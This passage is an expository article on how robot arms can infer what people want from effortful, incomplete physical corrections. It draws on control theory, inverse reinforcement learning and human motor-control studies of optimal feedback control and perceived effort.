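# Inferring What People Want from Effortful, Incomplete Physical Corrections of Robots

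## What a physical correction is and what a robot can do with it

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist by which a person deliberately changes what a moving robot is doing. Robot arms increasingly work within reach of people in factories, hospitals and homes, and when one moves wrongly, the quickest way to correct it is often by hand. For example, an arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table might hold it too high, and a person sitting next to the arm, worried that the cup could slip and break, might press the arm down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) centers on this situation. Suppose the arm's plan keeps the cup 40 cm above the table, the person would like it at 20 cm, and the press lowers it by 12 cm before the person stops.

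The person could instead demonstrate the whole motion, but that means coordinating many joints over time. Zhang and Dragan (2018) point out in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* that moving the arm at a single moment is much easier, though it also gives the robot much less information. Much of current robotics doesn't use force. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) report in *TATIC* that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into robot movements, rarely take force as an input.

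### How an arm gives way

How far the cup moves under a press depends on the arm's controller as well as on the person. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper around its planned path. For the height of the cup, the rule is

$$M(\ddot{x}-\ddot{x}_r)+B(\dot{x}-\dot{x}_r)+K(x-x_r)=f$$

where $x$ is the actual height, $x_r$ the planned height and $f$ the person's force; one dot stands for speed and two for acceleration. The engineer chooses the apparent mass $M$, the damping $B$ and the stiffness $K$. Once the hand holds the cup at a steady height, only the spring term remains, and the displacement equals the force divided by $K$. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, 12 cm takes 12 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.2 kg. The full 20 cm would take 20 newtons, for as long as the person wants the cup to stay there. On release the spring carries the cup back to 40 cm.

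Admittance control runs the calculation the other way round. An impedance controller registers a motion and answers with a force, whereas an admittance controller measures a force and answers with a motion, as Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen (2018), in *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction*, explain. A simple version is

$$m\ddot{x}_r+b\dot{x}_r=f$$

and the arm then moves like a free mass $m$ in a thick fluid with damping $b$. A steady 12 newtons against a damping of 60 newton-seconds per metre lowers the cup at 20 cm per second. The choice between the two methods often follows the hardware. Impedance control needs direct command of the joint torques, and many robots, industrial ones especially, accept only positions or velocities. For those machines, Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020), in *Variable impedance control and learning*, describe the usual way out: add a force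 sensor and use admittance control.

The formula above has no spring. *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* (2020) omits it because a spring would pull the arm back to where it started. *Adaptive Admittance Control for Safety-Critical Physical Human Robot Collaboration* (2022) includes one, so the person's force shifts the reference path away from the plan, and the path returns as the force fades. Both use admittance control, but whether the cup rises again after release depends on the spring and on what the planner does next.

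### From a push to an objective

None of these equations contains what the person wants. To represent that, researchers write an objective as weights on features. A feature is a measurable aspect of a motion, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt or its distance from a laptop. The score of a whole trajectory $\xi$ is then

$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta_1\Phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_N\Phi_N(\xi)$$

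where $\Phi_i$ is the total of feature $i$ along the motion and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The robot plans the trajectory that scores best under the weights it currently has. An arm that carries the cup at 40 cm may be executing its plan perfectly, with too little weight on staying low.

Bajcsy and colleagues also subtract an effort penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the square of the person's push, since people would rather see the task done properly without touching the robot. The penalty for holding the cup down by the full 20 cm is nearly three times the penalty for holding it down by 12. They take the list of features as given, which is a strong assumption. If the person dislikes the height for a reason that no feature captures, no choice of weights can express it.

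Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for working out an objective from behaviour that is assumed to serve it. In its plainest form it looks for weights under which the observed motion $\xi^*$ scores at least as well as every alternative:

$$R(\xi^*;\theta)\ge R(\xi;\theta)\quad\text{for all }\xi$$

Usually many sets of weights pass this test. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ambiguity is inherent, because behaviour reveals only how options compare, and two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. The downward press could mean that the person wants the cup low or that they want it away from their face, and these wishes would require different movements once the person stands up. More data helps, particularly from varied settings. The largest real-world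 application that Rawat and Rust know of, which estimated route preferences for Google Maps, used data from 110 million trips, while the arm has only one press to learn from, lasting perhaps a second.

People also choose imperfectly. The noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, assumes that they choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out, a person picks an option $c$ from a choice set $C$ with probability

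$$P(c\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c);\theta)\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c');\theta)\big)}$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the robot motion that the option leads to. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person chooses: at zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best option. If one option scores a single point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at $\beta=1$ and 20 times as likely at $\beta=3$. Bayes' rule turns the formula round, so that an observed choice yields a probability for each candidate set of weights.

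What a robot infers from a correction depends heavily on the choice set $C$. Jeon and colleagues let $C$ contain every displacement of the robot's arm that the person could have used, and they warn that the robot may get this set wrong because it never observes the set. For example, someone with a weak shoulder can produce fewer displacements than someone without one.

If the score covers only the task, the model can also get the noise wrong. It predicts that presses will scatter above and below the wanted height, whereas a person who is saving effort will tend to stop short every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, inferring the correct reward from their behaviour alone is impossible. Including effort in the score fixes part of this problem, provided that the robot has the right $\lambda$ for the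 person pushing.

### Resist, follow or learn

The oldest approach is to treat a push as a disturbance. The robot assumes that its own plan is correct and resists. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the same 12 newtons shift the cup by 6 mm, and when the person lets go, the robot returns to its planned path at 40 cm. This is reasonable if the push was an accidental bump, but a person who is trying to correct the robot has to work against its resistance.

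A more accommodating robot follows the push until the person lets go. It may act like a soft spring, or it may switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors carry only the arm's own weight and the person moves it freely. But the robot's plan has not changed, and the arm resumes it afterward. Someone who wants the cup kept low therefore has to keep pressing until it reaches the table. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) observe in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that standard controllers keep the robot's objective fixed during contact.

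Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers proposed treating the push as evidence about the objective. If the robot's plan was the best one under its weights, and a person made the effort to change it, then the weights are probably wrong. The robot uses an online learning method to raise the weight on staying low and replan the rest of the motion during the task, so the cup stays lower after the person lets go. The new weights can also change parts of the motion that the person did not correct. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a robot that someone has corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second.

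A robot that learns from corrections still uses impedance control to track each new plan, so it gives way when pushed. Learning changes only the trajectory that the controller's virtual spring pulls the robot towards afterwards. To learn from a push, the robot must assume that the contact was intentional. If it mistakes an accidental bump for a correction, it will change its objective for no reason.

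### What the push leaves out

The robot's sensors measure the force and displacement of a push, but not the change the person wanted. Because pushing takes effort, the displacement can be smaller than that change. The correction fraction, $k$, is the share of the error that a person removes with one correction. A 12 cm press looks the same to the robot whether the person wanted the cup 12 cm lower and finished the job ($k=1$), wanted 20 cm and stopped at 60 per cent, or was tired, wanted 30 cm and stopped at 40 per cent.

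This first kind of incompleteness is under-correction, where a correction goes the right way but stops too soon. We would expect it if people balance task success against effort when they move, as the theory of optimal feedback control holds. A person may also stop deliberately once the robot's behaviour is tolerable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that corrected behaviour need not be what the person wants overall and may only be an acceptable recovery from what the robot was doing. On that reading, we can infer from the press that the person prefers 28 cm to 40 cm, but not whether they would like 20 cm even better.

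Corrections can also be too brief or too local. The person presses at one point of the path but presumably wants the cup low all the way along. Zhang and Dragan stress that the robot observes only one point of the intended trajectory, the motion the person had in mind. If the robot follows the correction literally, its path dips at that point and jerks back up. Spreading the change along the path looks more natural, and in their simulations it worked better in simple scenes. In cluttered scenes, a wide spread was more likely to cause wrong updates to other features, because it also changed how the path passed objects the person had not been thinking about.

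A push can also be local in space. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can attend to only one arm at a time, and steering that arm away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other and squeezes the bag. A robot that interprets this push in isolation will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed. A short push also leaves the type of request unclear. Song and colleagues sort short pushes into five kinds: guide, yield, slow, stop and switch to another target. Longer guidance would remove some of this doubt but tire the person.

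People sometimes leave an error uncorrected. For example, a robot may carry a cup 5 cm too high while the person has a newspaper in both hands and doesn't push it down. In the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, doing nothing can also count as a choice. A person who could have switched the robot off and did not has chosen the motion the robot was going to make. Applied carelessly to pushes, this would treat the absence of a push as approval. But whether people step in depends on more than the size of the error. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) list the robot's progress, its legibility and its fit with what people expect among the influences. They also cite their earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner, sometimes needlessly, when a robot appears more competent. If such factors can prompt people to intervene, they can also keep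 people from intervening when the robot is wrong.

### Why misreading a push is a safety question

Learning too little from a push is not a safe default, because the robot keeps doing the wrong thing. The cup goes back up to 40 cm, and the person has to reach in again, close to a moving arm and hot coffee. After a few rounds, they may give up. A robot that treats a lack of corrections as approval would then grow more confident in the bad plan, even though the person was just too tired to object.

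A robot can also do harm by reading too much into a correction. Suppose it assumes that everyone stops after making 40 per cent of the change they want. It interprets the 12 cm press as a wish for 30 cm and lowers the cup to 10 cm above the table, half the height the person wanted, possibly with their hand in the way. The robot may also infer a preference about a feature the person never meant to change. Losey and colleagues describe someone who pushes the cup towards the table and accidentally changes its orientation as well. If the robot learns from every change it measures, it may treat a tilted cup as part of the objective and spill the coffee.

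When a robot arm starts to move by itself, the person touching it may well tense up, which can destabilize the arm. Keemink and colleagues note that a robot and a human can each be stable alone but unstable in contact, and that an admittance-controlled arm tuned to feel very light becomes unstable against a stiffened limb.

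## Why people correct only part of an error

Someone who wants the cup 20 cm lower but moves it only 12 cm may be balancing task success against effort, as optimal feedback control predicts. The theory also accounts for noise and delay in people's senses. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) applied it to movements such as passing the hand through a series of targets or throwing a ball. The theory gives several reasons why a person might stop 8 cm short, and a robot would need to respond differently to each.

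### From noisy senses to a correction

The theory describes the arm and its surroundings by a state $x$, a list of numbers that includes the position and speed of the hand, the force in the muscles and the location of the target. Time runs in short steps, each 10 milliseconds long in Todorov and Jordan's simulations:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{motor noise},\qquad y_t=Hx_t+\text{sensory noise}$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the arm would continue to move without a motor command, and $B$ describes how the command $u$ changes that movement. Motor noise grows with the command, so stronger pushes are less accurate. The person can't observe $x$ directly and receives only the sensory signals $y$. The matrix $H$ determines which parts of $x$ the senses can register. In the simpler simulations, these signals arrived 50 milliseconds late.

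Reacting to the raw signals would mean reacting to the past. The theory therefore assumes that the nervous system keeps a running estimate $\hat{x}$ of the state:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1}=A\hat{x}_t+Bu_t+K_t(y_t-H\hat{x}_t)$$

The first two terms predict where the arm will be, given the command it has just received. The last term compares the sensory signals with the signals the estimate predicted and moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference. This fraction, $K_t$, is larger when the senses are more reliable.

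The best series of commands is the one with the lowest expected cost:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left(x_t^\top Q_t x_t+u_t^\top R\,u_t\right)$$

The first term is the squared task error. $Q_t$ sets which errors count and when, and for a simple reach it can be zero until the hand is due to arrive. The second term is the effort cost, the square of the motor command weighted by $R$, so a command twice as strong costs four times as much. Engineers call this form linear-quadratic, after the linear equations of motion and the squares in the cost. Its solution is a command proportional to the estimated state:

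$$u_t=-L_t\hat{x}_t,\qquad L_t=\left(R+B^\top S_{t+1}B+N_{t+1}\right)^{-1}B^\top S_{t+1}A$$

$L_t$ is the feedback gain, which sets how strongly the person corrects. $S_{t+1}$ is the penalty a deviation will incur from the next step to the end of the movement if the person acts optimally, and it is computed backwards from the end. $N_{t+1}$ is the penalty due to noise in the command. Since $R$ and $N_{t+1}$ are both inside the inverse, a larger penalty on effort or a noisier arm makes the correction weaker. In the simplest case, a single noiseless step with weight $w$ on the remaining error and $r$ on effort, the best correction removes a fraction $w/(w+r)$ of the error, which is below 1 whenever $r > 0$.

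### The minimal intervention principle

Some deviations $\delta$ don't affect how the task turns out, and for these $S_{t+1}A\delta=0$. The formula for the gain then gives $L_t\delta=0$, so the best command doesn't respond to the deviation. This is the minimal intervention principle, which says that people correct a deviation only as far as it harms the task. Correcting a harmless deviation would take effort and add motor noise for no benefit.

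Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002), derive the principle for a much wider class of systems, including nonlinear ones. Let $v(x)$ be the cost that remains from state $x$ onwards under the best possible control, and let $g$ be the slope of $v$ at the state the deviation leads to. To a first approximation, a small deviation $\delta$ changes the remaining cost by $\delta^\top g$, and the amount of correction along the deviation is $\delta^\top BR^{-1}B^\top g$. Both expressions contain $g$, so when $g$ is zero, the deviation doesn't change the remaining cost and the controller doesn't correct it. Deviations that add more cost tend to bring stronger corrections. The derivation holds only for small deviations. For larger ones, Todorov and Jordan generated 100 random linear-quadratic problems and found that cost and correction correlated positively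 at every time step.

The principle also addresses an old puzzle in the study of movement. A hand can reach a target along infinitely many paths, and people rarely repeat a movement exactly, yet they reliably achieve what they set out to do. Earlier models had the nervous system choose one path in advance and then track it, which optimal feedback control makes unnecessary. In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. If one drifts 2 cm off, the response that takes the least effort, measured as the sum of the squared corrections, is for each to move 1 cm, because $1^2+1^2$ is half of $2^2$. If both drift the same way, neither needs to do anything. The simulated points always stopped close together, but where they met varied a good deal.

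People show a similar pattern. Todorov and Jordan reanalysed an experiment in which eight people either moved a hand through six targets or traced a smooth curve. Variability rose and fell more along the path when people only had to hit targets. The range of the variance divided by its mean was 2.10 with targets and 1.43 with curves. People let the hand wander between targets, where it did no harm.

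A robot should not treat an uncorrected error as approved. If it holds a cup too high and 3 cm too far to the left, a person may press the cup down and ignore the sideways error. The robot can infer only that the sideways position matters less to the person than the height, or takes more effort to change.

### Wide targets and narrow ones

If people correct only what matters, they should respond less to a sideways error when the target is wide. Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues (2018), in *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, tested this with nine people, who reached 20 cm towards a target that was either 1 cm or more than 30 cm wide. During some reaches, a device vibrated the biceps or triceps. Vibration makes a muscle seem longer than it is, so people corrected a displacement that had not happened. A robotic handle kept the hand on a straight path, and the force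 people applied against the sides of that path measured their correction.

When the biceps vibrated during reaches away from the body, people pushed with an average of 3.6 newtons for the narrow target and 2.3 for the wide one. When the triceps vibrated during reaches towards the body, the forces were 2.4 and 1.5 newtons. Corrections were 34 to 37 per cent smaller for wide targets. The difference appeared about 100 milliseconds after the vibration began, which Keyser and colleagues consider too early for a voluntary response.

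If people had been completely indifferent to the sideways position, they would not have corrected it at all, but about two thirds of the correction remained. Keyser and colleagues offer two explanations. Some fast reflexes may not depend on the task. Alternatively, people may counter sideways motion early because it makes it harder to stop the hand at the target. They suggest having people reach through the target without stopping, which should shrink the correction further only if the second explanation is right.

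The accuracy a person wants can also change during a movement, such as when a robot carries a cup from open space to a crowded table. In *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online* (De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre, 2022), 14 people reached for a target that began 30 cm wide. The target then stayed that width, shrank at 30 or 45.8 cm per second, or suddenly became a 2.5 cm square. In about half of the trials, a robot pushed the hand sideways with 9 newtons. The faster the target narrowed, the more strongly people resisted the push and the closer to the centre they finished, although the sudden switch and the fast shrinkage led to similar final positions.

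A second experiment, with ten other people, applied the push later, when the target was already narrower. Relative to the force of the push, the muscle responses did not differ measurably from those in the first experiment. De Comite and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to the rate of narrowing, not just to the width at that moment. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on finding no difference between two small groups. Both experiments showed the more basic result that people adjust their corrections during a single reach.

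It also calls for a change to the theory, since the standard model computes all its gains before the movement starts. *Continuous evaluation of cost-to-go for flexible reaching control and online decisions* (De Comite, Lefèvre and Crevecoeur, 2023) shows that a model that recomputes these gains at every step reproduces the results for shrinking targets. So a robot that estimates how fully someone corrects at the start of a motion should not assume the same figure applies at the end.

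### Late jumps and uncertain targets

People can leave a correction incomplete even when they have time to finish it. In *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, Liu and Todorov (2007) tested whether lack of time was enough to explain incomplete corrections. Seven people moved a pointer 30 cm across a table toward a target that could jump 5 cm at right angles to the movement after 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. They stopped significantly further short of the target's new position after the latest jump than after the earlier ones. The late correction lasted about 400 milliseconds, which was long enough to reach the target, since an accurate 5 cm movement normally takes a little under 300.

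Liu and Todorov's model reproduces this with an objective that has three terms: accuracy, coming to a complete stop, and energy. The model's gain on position peaks early in the movement and falls towards the end, because a strong pull towards the target at the last moment would act like a stiff spring and make the hand oscillate just when it has to stop. Late corrections also need large commands, which take a lot of energy and are noisy. If effort grows with the square of the command, making a correction in one step takes ten times as much effort as spreading the same total command over ten steps.

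If stopping is part of the problem, people should correct more fully when they don't have to stop. In a second experiment, eight people reached around an obstacle to touch a board held by a robot. The robot could move the board 9 cm to the side early or late in the reach. In some sessions people had to touch the board gently, while in others they could hit it as hard as they liked. When the board moved late, their corrections fell short by less if hitting was allowed, even though those movements were faster. A third experiment, with ten people and a slowly falling target that made the time limit visible, gave the same result. Liu and Todorov could analyse only trials without errors, which made up 79 per cent of the total in the second experiment and 58 per cent in the third, so many of the hardest attempts are missing from the data.

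Time is still one factor among several. People in the second experiment overran the time limit in 40 per cent of the trials that combined a late jump with a gentle touch, apparently preferring a late arrival to a larger miss. *Time-to-Target Simplifies Optimal Control of Visuomotor Feedback Responses* (Česonis and Franklin, 2020) compared five reaching conditions and found that people's visual corrections differed only where the time left to reach the target differed.

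Ample time doesn't guarantee a full correction either. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2017) asked 16 people to place a finger at the balance point of a pictured dumbbell, two discs 24 cm apart. The balance point was the midpoint when the discs were equal, but people had to estimate it when they were unequal, and the spread of their answers rose from 0.40 to 1.02 cm. They couldn't see their finger during the reach, only a cursor that reappeared near the end. In two thirds of the test trials, the cursor reappeared about 0.5 or 1.5 cm to one side of the finger. People then had three seconds to adjust, but on average they stopped moving after 1.6 seconds.

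People left 3 per cent of the shift uncorrected with equal discs and 16 per cent with unequal discs. For a shift of 1.5 cm, that is about 0.5 mm and 2.4 mm. Nobody reported noticing the shifts. The larger remainder did not measurably lower their scores, because they were already missing the balance point by more than that. Leaving 16 per cent uncorrected with the equal discs would have lost them about one point out of ten per trial. Acerbi and colleagues suggest that people were "optimally lazy".

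This result is a problem for the linear-quadratic form. When the cost is squared error, uncertainty about the target adds a fixed amount to the expected cost, whatever the person does. People should then correct the same share of the shift with both kinds of dumbbell, and a squared-error model failed to reproduce the difference. Acerbi and colleagues could explain it with a cost that levels off for large errors, as their scoring system did, plus a cost for adjusting. If the balance point could be anywhere within a couple of centimetres, moving the finger by 2 millimetres hardly improves the expected score, and even a slight reluctance to move can outweigh the gain. They could not rule out every other explanation, such as people treating the reappearing cursor as new evidence about where the balance point was.

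### Effort, time, uncertainty and indifference

Effort is the cause with the least direct evidence in these experiments. Liu and Todorov acknowledge that they needed an energy penalty to make their model fit but did not demonstrate it separately, and Acerbi and colleagues leave open whether their adjustment penalty reflects energy, time or mental work. Yet the other causes partly depend on effort. A person who was unsure of the target but found adjusting effortless would still correct all the way to their best guess, and a rushed correction is unattractive partly because large commands take more effort.

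In the cup example, what would make the person correct more depends on why they stopped. If effort made them stop at 12 cm, a softer arm should bring them closer to 20 cm. If they noticed the error only when the cup had almost reached the table, an earlier chance should lead to a fuller correction. If they are unsure how low the cup needs to be, they might press further once they can see the edge of the shelf it has to pass under. If they are content with anything below 30 cm, they have already finished, so none of these changes would matter, and a robot that added the missing 8 cm would be making a change they had not asked for.

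### Can a cost function fit anything?

A modeller with enough freedom to choose the weights in the cost after seeing the behaviour can make many behaviours look optimal. The effort weight is the hardest to justify here. Todorov and Jordan note that if it is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all, so they kept it small enough to avoid unrealistic biases and made it a hundred times smaller still for a heavier model arm. Liu and Todorov adjusted theirs to fit the data and knew of no clear way to estimate it independently. The theory therefore doesn't predict from first principles whether someone will remove 60 or 90 per cent of an error.

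The model is better at predicting whether corrections will shrink or grow. It predicts that they shrink when the target is wide and grow when the hand no longer has to stop, and the experiments could have contradicted these predictions but did not. A rival model, in which the hand follows the smoothest possible path to the target, wrongly predicted complete corrections even when the target jumped latest in the movement.

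Critics have also asked how much of a model's good fit comes from what the modellers put in by hand. Rigoux and Guigon (2012), in *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control*, note that Liu and Todorov's first model took the durations of the corrected movements from the data. In their own model, durations emerge from a trade-off between reward and effort. With its parameters set on undisturbed reaches, it reproduced the paths and durations that followed target jumps. They also used the travel times of marmosets and tamarins to predict correctly that marmosets, but not tamarins, would give up a larger reward if it was far enough away. Predicting one behaviour after fitting another is a much harder test than fitting a single curve. But only the ratio between the value of the reward and the penalty for effort matters in this model, so a weak correction could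 come from someone who cares little about the result or from someone who finds pushing hard.

Experimenters can also limit this freedom by setting the cost themselves. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had people steer a randomly drifting virtual ball and deducted points for missing the target and for the control they used. People's behaviour depended on the variability of the cost as well as its average, whereas the standard theory considers only the average. A person may therefore correct a robot more or less strongly because they dislike risk, even if the expected result is the same.

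Assumptions about what the person believes give the theory more freedom to fit different results. Todorov and Jordan discuss an experiment in which a visual distortion made straight reaches look curved, and people changed their movements to undo about a quarter of the distortion. They argue that the theory doesn't necessarily predict zero change, even though the hand still reached the target. Its prediction depends on whether the nervous system attributes the error to vision or to the arm, and they say several equally plausible assumptions lead to different answers. This may be true, but having so many acceptable assumptions makes the theory harder to refute.

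Pure feedback is also not always the best strategy. The standard model assumes that a person's movement doesn't affect how well they can sense what is happening. *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough* (Yeo, Franklin and Wolpert, 2016) describes an experiment in which it did. A cursor was visible only while the hand moved in a particular direction, and it was more visible the faster the hand moved. With practice, people switched from straight reaches to curved ones that brought the cursor into view as they neared the target. The best controller for this task adds a feedforward command, which is planned in advance instead of computed from the current error. Similarly, someone might push a robot's arm aside partly to see the cup better, and not because they want the robot to carry it along a different path.

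### From one's own arm to a robot's

In nearly all of these experiments, people were correcting their own hand movements, often with very little load. Keyser and colleagues rested each participant's arm on an air sled that made movement almost frictionless, and participants in Acerbi and colleagues' study had to move a finger 2 cm at most. Holding the cup down, by contrast, takes a steady 12 newtons. If people leave 16 per cent of an error when correcting it takes almost no effort, we would expect them to leave more when they have to push against a robot. How much more depends on how strongly they want to avoid the effort, which we can't estimate from these studies.

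People also take longer to start correcting a robot than to produce the responses that Keyser and colleagues measured at around 100 milliseconds, which start in a person's own muscles when their arm seems to be in the wrong place. Someone watching a robot carry a cup too high first has to notice the error, decide that it is worth correcting and reach for the robot's arm. The fast responses occur only after contact, and some may simply resist the robot's motion without expressing any wish about the cup.

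The extension looks mathematically straightforward. The matrices $A$ and $B$ would have to describe the robot's mass, damping and stiffness as well as the human arm's. The person would also have to learn how the combination behaves, and there is some evidence that people can do this. *Optimal Control Predicts Human Performance on Objects with Internal Degrees of Freedom* fitted a model with a sensory and motor delay of 100 milliseconds to the paths of six people handling objects that could move relative to the hand. Unlike those objects, a robot that learns from a push may change its plan while the person is still pushing, which would make the person's predictions wrong halfway through the correction.

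Liu and Todorov's experiments come closest to real contact with a robot. When the robot could absorb the impact, people hit the board about three times as hard as when they had to touch it gently. Nobody had asked them to hit harder, but they had found that they could let the robot stop their hand. People may likewise push hard on a stiff robot arm partly because it is a convenient way to stop moving, and a robot that measures only the force could mistake the push for a strong preference.

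## What a push costs, and how fatigue raises the price

Optimal feedback control does not specify how to measure the effort that people weigh against task success. According to Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, modellers have usually squared the forces or motor commands, largely because squares are mathematically convenient. A robot that infers an objective from a push must also assume some measure of effort, because how much of an error people leave uncorrected depends on which measure is right.

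### Three measures of effort

For a push with force $f(t)$, the two simplest measures are squared force and plain force, each added up over time:

$$E_{\text{squared}}=\int f(t)^2\,dt,\qquad E_{\text{linear}}=\int |f(t)|\,dt$$

Squared force times duration and force times duration can rank the same pushes differently. Holding the cup down with 12 newtons for one second scores 144 on squared force times duration, and so does holding it with 6 newtons for four seconds. On force times duration, the longer, gentler push scores 24 and the other scores 12.

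Metabolic energy is the chemical energy the body uses. Researchers calculate it from the oxygen a person consumes and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. For reaches that nothing resists, Saleri Lunazzi, Reynaud and Thura (2021), in *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*, use a formula that an earlier study fitted to such measurements:

$$e=15\,m\,t+\frac{77\,m\,d^{1.1}}{t^{1.7}}$$

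Here $e$ is the energy in joules, $m$ the mass of the arm in kilograms, $d$ the distance in metres and $t$ the duration in seconds. The first term grows with the duration of the movement, and the second is larger for faster movements. A 12 cm reach with a 3.5 kg arm uses about 94 joules if it lasts 0.6 seconds and 113 joules if it lasts 2 seconds. It uses the least energy, 78 joules, when it lasts about 0.94 seconds. The formula has no term for a robot that pushes back, so researchers have to measure the energy of resisted movements directly.

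The choice of measure changes what a robot should infer from a press that stops short. Suppose the penalty for the remaining error is $w$ times its square. If effort grows with the square of the push, a person removes the same share of every error, as in the formula $w/(w+r)$ above. If effort grows in proportion to the push, at a rate $q$ per centimetre, the best correction of an error $D$ is

$$D-\frac{q}{2w}$$

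or nothing at all if this is negative. The person then leaves the same amount of every error, whatever its size. Take someone who lowers the cup by 12 cm when they want 20. With squared effort, they would leave 4 cm of a 10 cm error. With proportional effort, they would leave 8 cm of it, and they wouldn't touch an error of 8 cm or less.

### Curves of equal effort

Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017), in *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, measured which movements people find equally effortful by having them choose between pairs. Seventeen people moved a handle while a robot resisted with a constant force. On each trial they tried two movements, then repeated whichever had felt easier. One of the two was a reference with a fixed resistance. If someone chose the reference, the robot made the other movement 2 newtons lighter the next time; if not, 2 newtons heavier. The resistance settled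 around the level at which both movements felt equally effortful. Joining several such points gives a curve of equal effort. Short movements came with extra waiting time, so nobody could finish sooner by choosing them.

Distance made no measurable difference to how effortful a movement felt, as long as the duration stayed the same. People found moving 12 cm against 6 newtons as effortful as moving 20 cm against the same force. Duration made a large difference. A movement of 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt as effortful as one of less than 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. Moving the hand outward felt harder than moving it inward, by the equivalent of 0.9 to 1.5 newtons, probably because the muscles that pull the arm in are stronger.

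The curves were too shallow for effort to equal force times duration. On that measure, a movement that lasts twice as long feels the same only if the force halves, whereas on squared force a cut of 29 per cent is enough. To find out more exactly how force counts, Morel and colleagues had 16 other people choose between one movement against a force $f_1$ and two identical movements in a row against a force $f_2$. If two movements take twice the effort of one, people should be indifferent when

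$$E(f_1)=2E(f_2),\qquad E(f)=f^{\,p}+E_0$$

where $E_0$ is the effort of moving against no resistance. If effort were simply proportional to force, two movements at 9 newtons would feel like one at 18. For two participants whose results the paper shows in detail, the matching forces were 12 and 14 newtons. Across the group the exponent $p$ averaged about 2, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 1.56 to 2.48. Leaving aside the small fixed cost $E_0$, then, pressing twice as hard is about four times as effortful.

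This estimate depends on the assumption that two movements are exactly twice as effortful as one. If the second movement felt harder because the arm was already a little tired, the true exponent would be higher. The experiment also covers only modest forces. The handle could resist with at most 16 newtons, so the tested range includes the 12-newton press on the cup but not the 20-newton press.

Morel and colleagues conclude that metabolic energy can't easily explain these choices, because it rises with distance and roughly in proportion to force. Cos (2017), in *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making*, agrees and adds that minimising energy alone wouldn't explain why people move faster towards larger rewards. But Cos points out that the squared law may not apply to every kind of effort. In earlier experiments where people exerted force without moving, perceived effort grew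 almost in proportion to the force. A correction can involve both kinds of effort, since pressing the cup down is a resisted movement and holding it there is a static push.

### Effort in joules

Summerside and Ahmed first measured the metabolic energy of reaching, then tested how people value it. Twenty people breathed through a mouthpiece while making 20 cm reaches out and back against a robot. The robot resisted in proportion to their speed, at five levels of resistance starting at zero. In a later session, each person made 150 choices between five minutes of reaching without resistance and a gamble. The gamble carried a 53 to 95 per cent chance of five minutes of reaching at a given resistance, and otherwise five minutes of sitting quietly. At the end, they had to carry out three of their choices.

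In the model, the subjective cost of an option is $x^p$, where $x$ is its energy in joules. With an exponent above 1, each extra joule bothers a person more than the one before. The average exponent was 1.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.21, so the group valued effort roughly in proportion to its metabolic cost. Individuals differed widely, and Summerside and Ahmed describe about equal numbers as overvaluing and undervaluing effort. Of the 13 people whose choices clearly departed from an exponent of 1, eight overvalued effort and five undervalued it. Twelve people came back on another day and chose much as they had before, which suggests the differences between people are fairly stable.

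A person's energy use did not correlate with their exponent, and the group's average energy use predicted people's choices better than their own energy use did. A robot that monitored a user's breathing would therefore learn little about how much they dislike pushing.

The exponent of 1 applies to joules and the exponent of 2 that Morel and colleagues found applies to newtons, so both could be right if energy rises faster than force. Summerside and Ahmed found some sign that it does. A quadratic curve explained 97 per cent of the variation in average energy across resistances, and a straight line explained 95 per cent, but with only five levels of resistance the evidence is weak. The results on distance are harder to reconcile, because longer reaches use more energy but people did not find them more effortful. Morel and colleagues also asked people about a movement of a second or two, while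 Summerside and Ahmed asked about five minutes of continuous reaching. A press on a robot arm is much closer to the single movement, so squared force looks like the better starting assumption for one correction, at least up to about 16 newtons.

### Decisions that energy hardly affects

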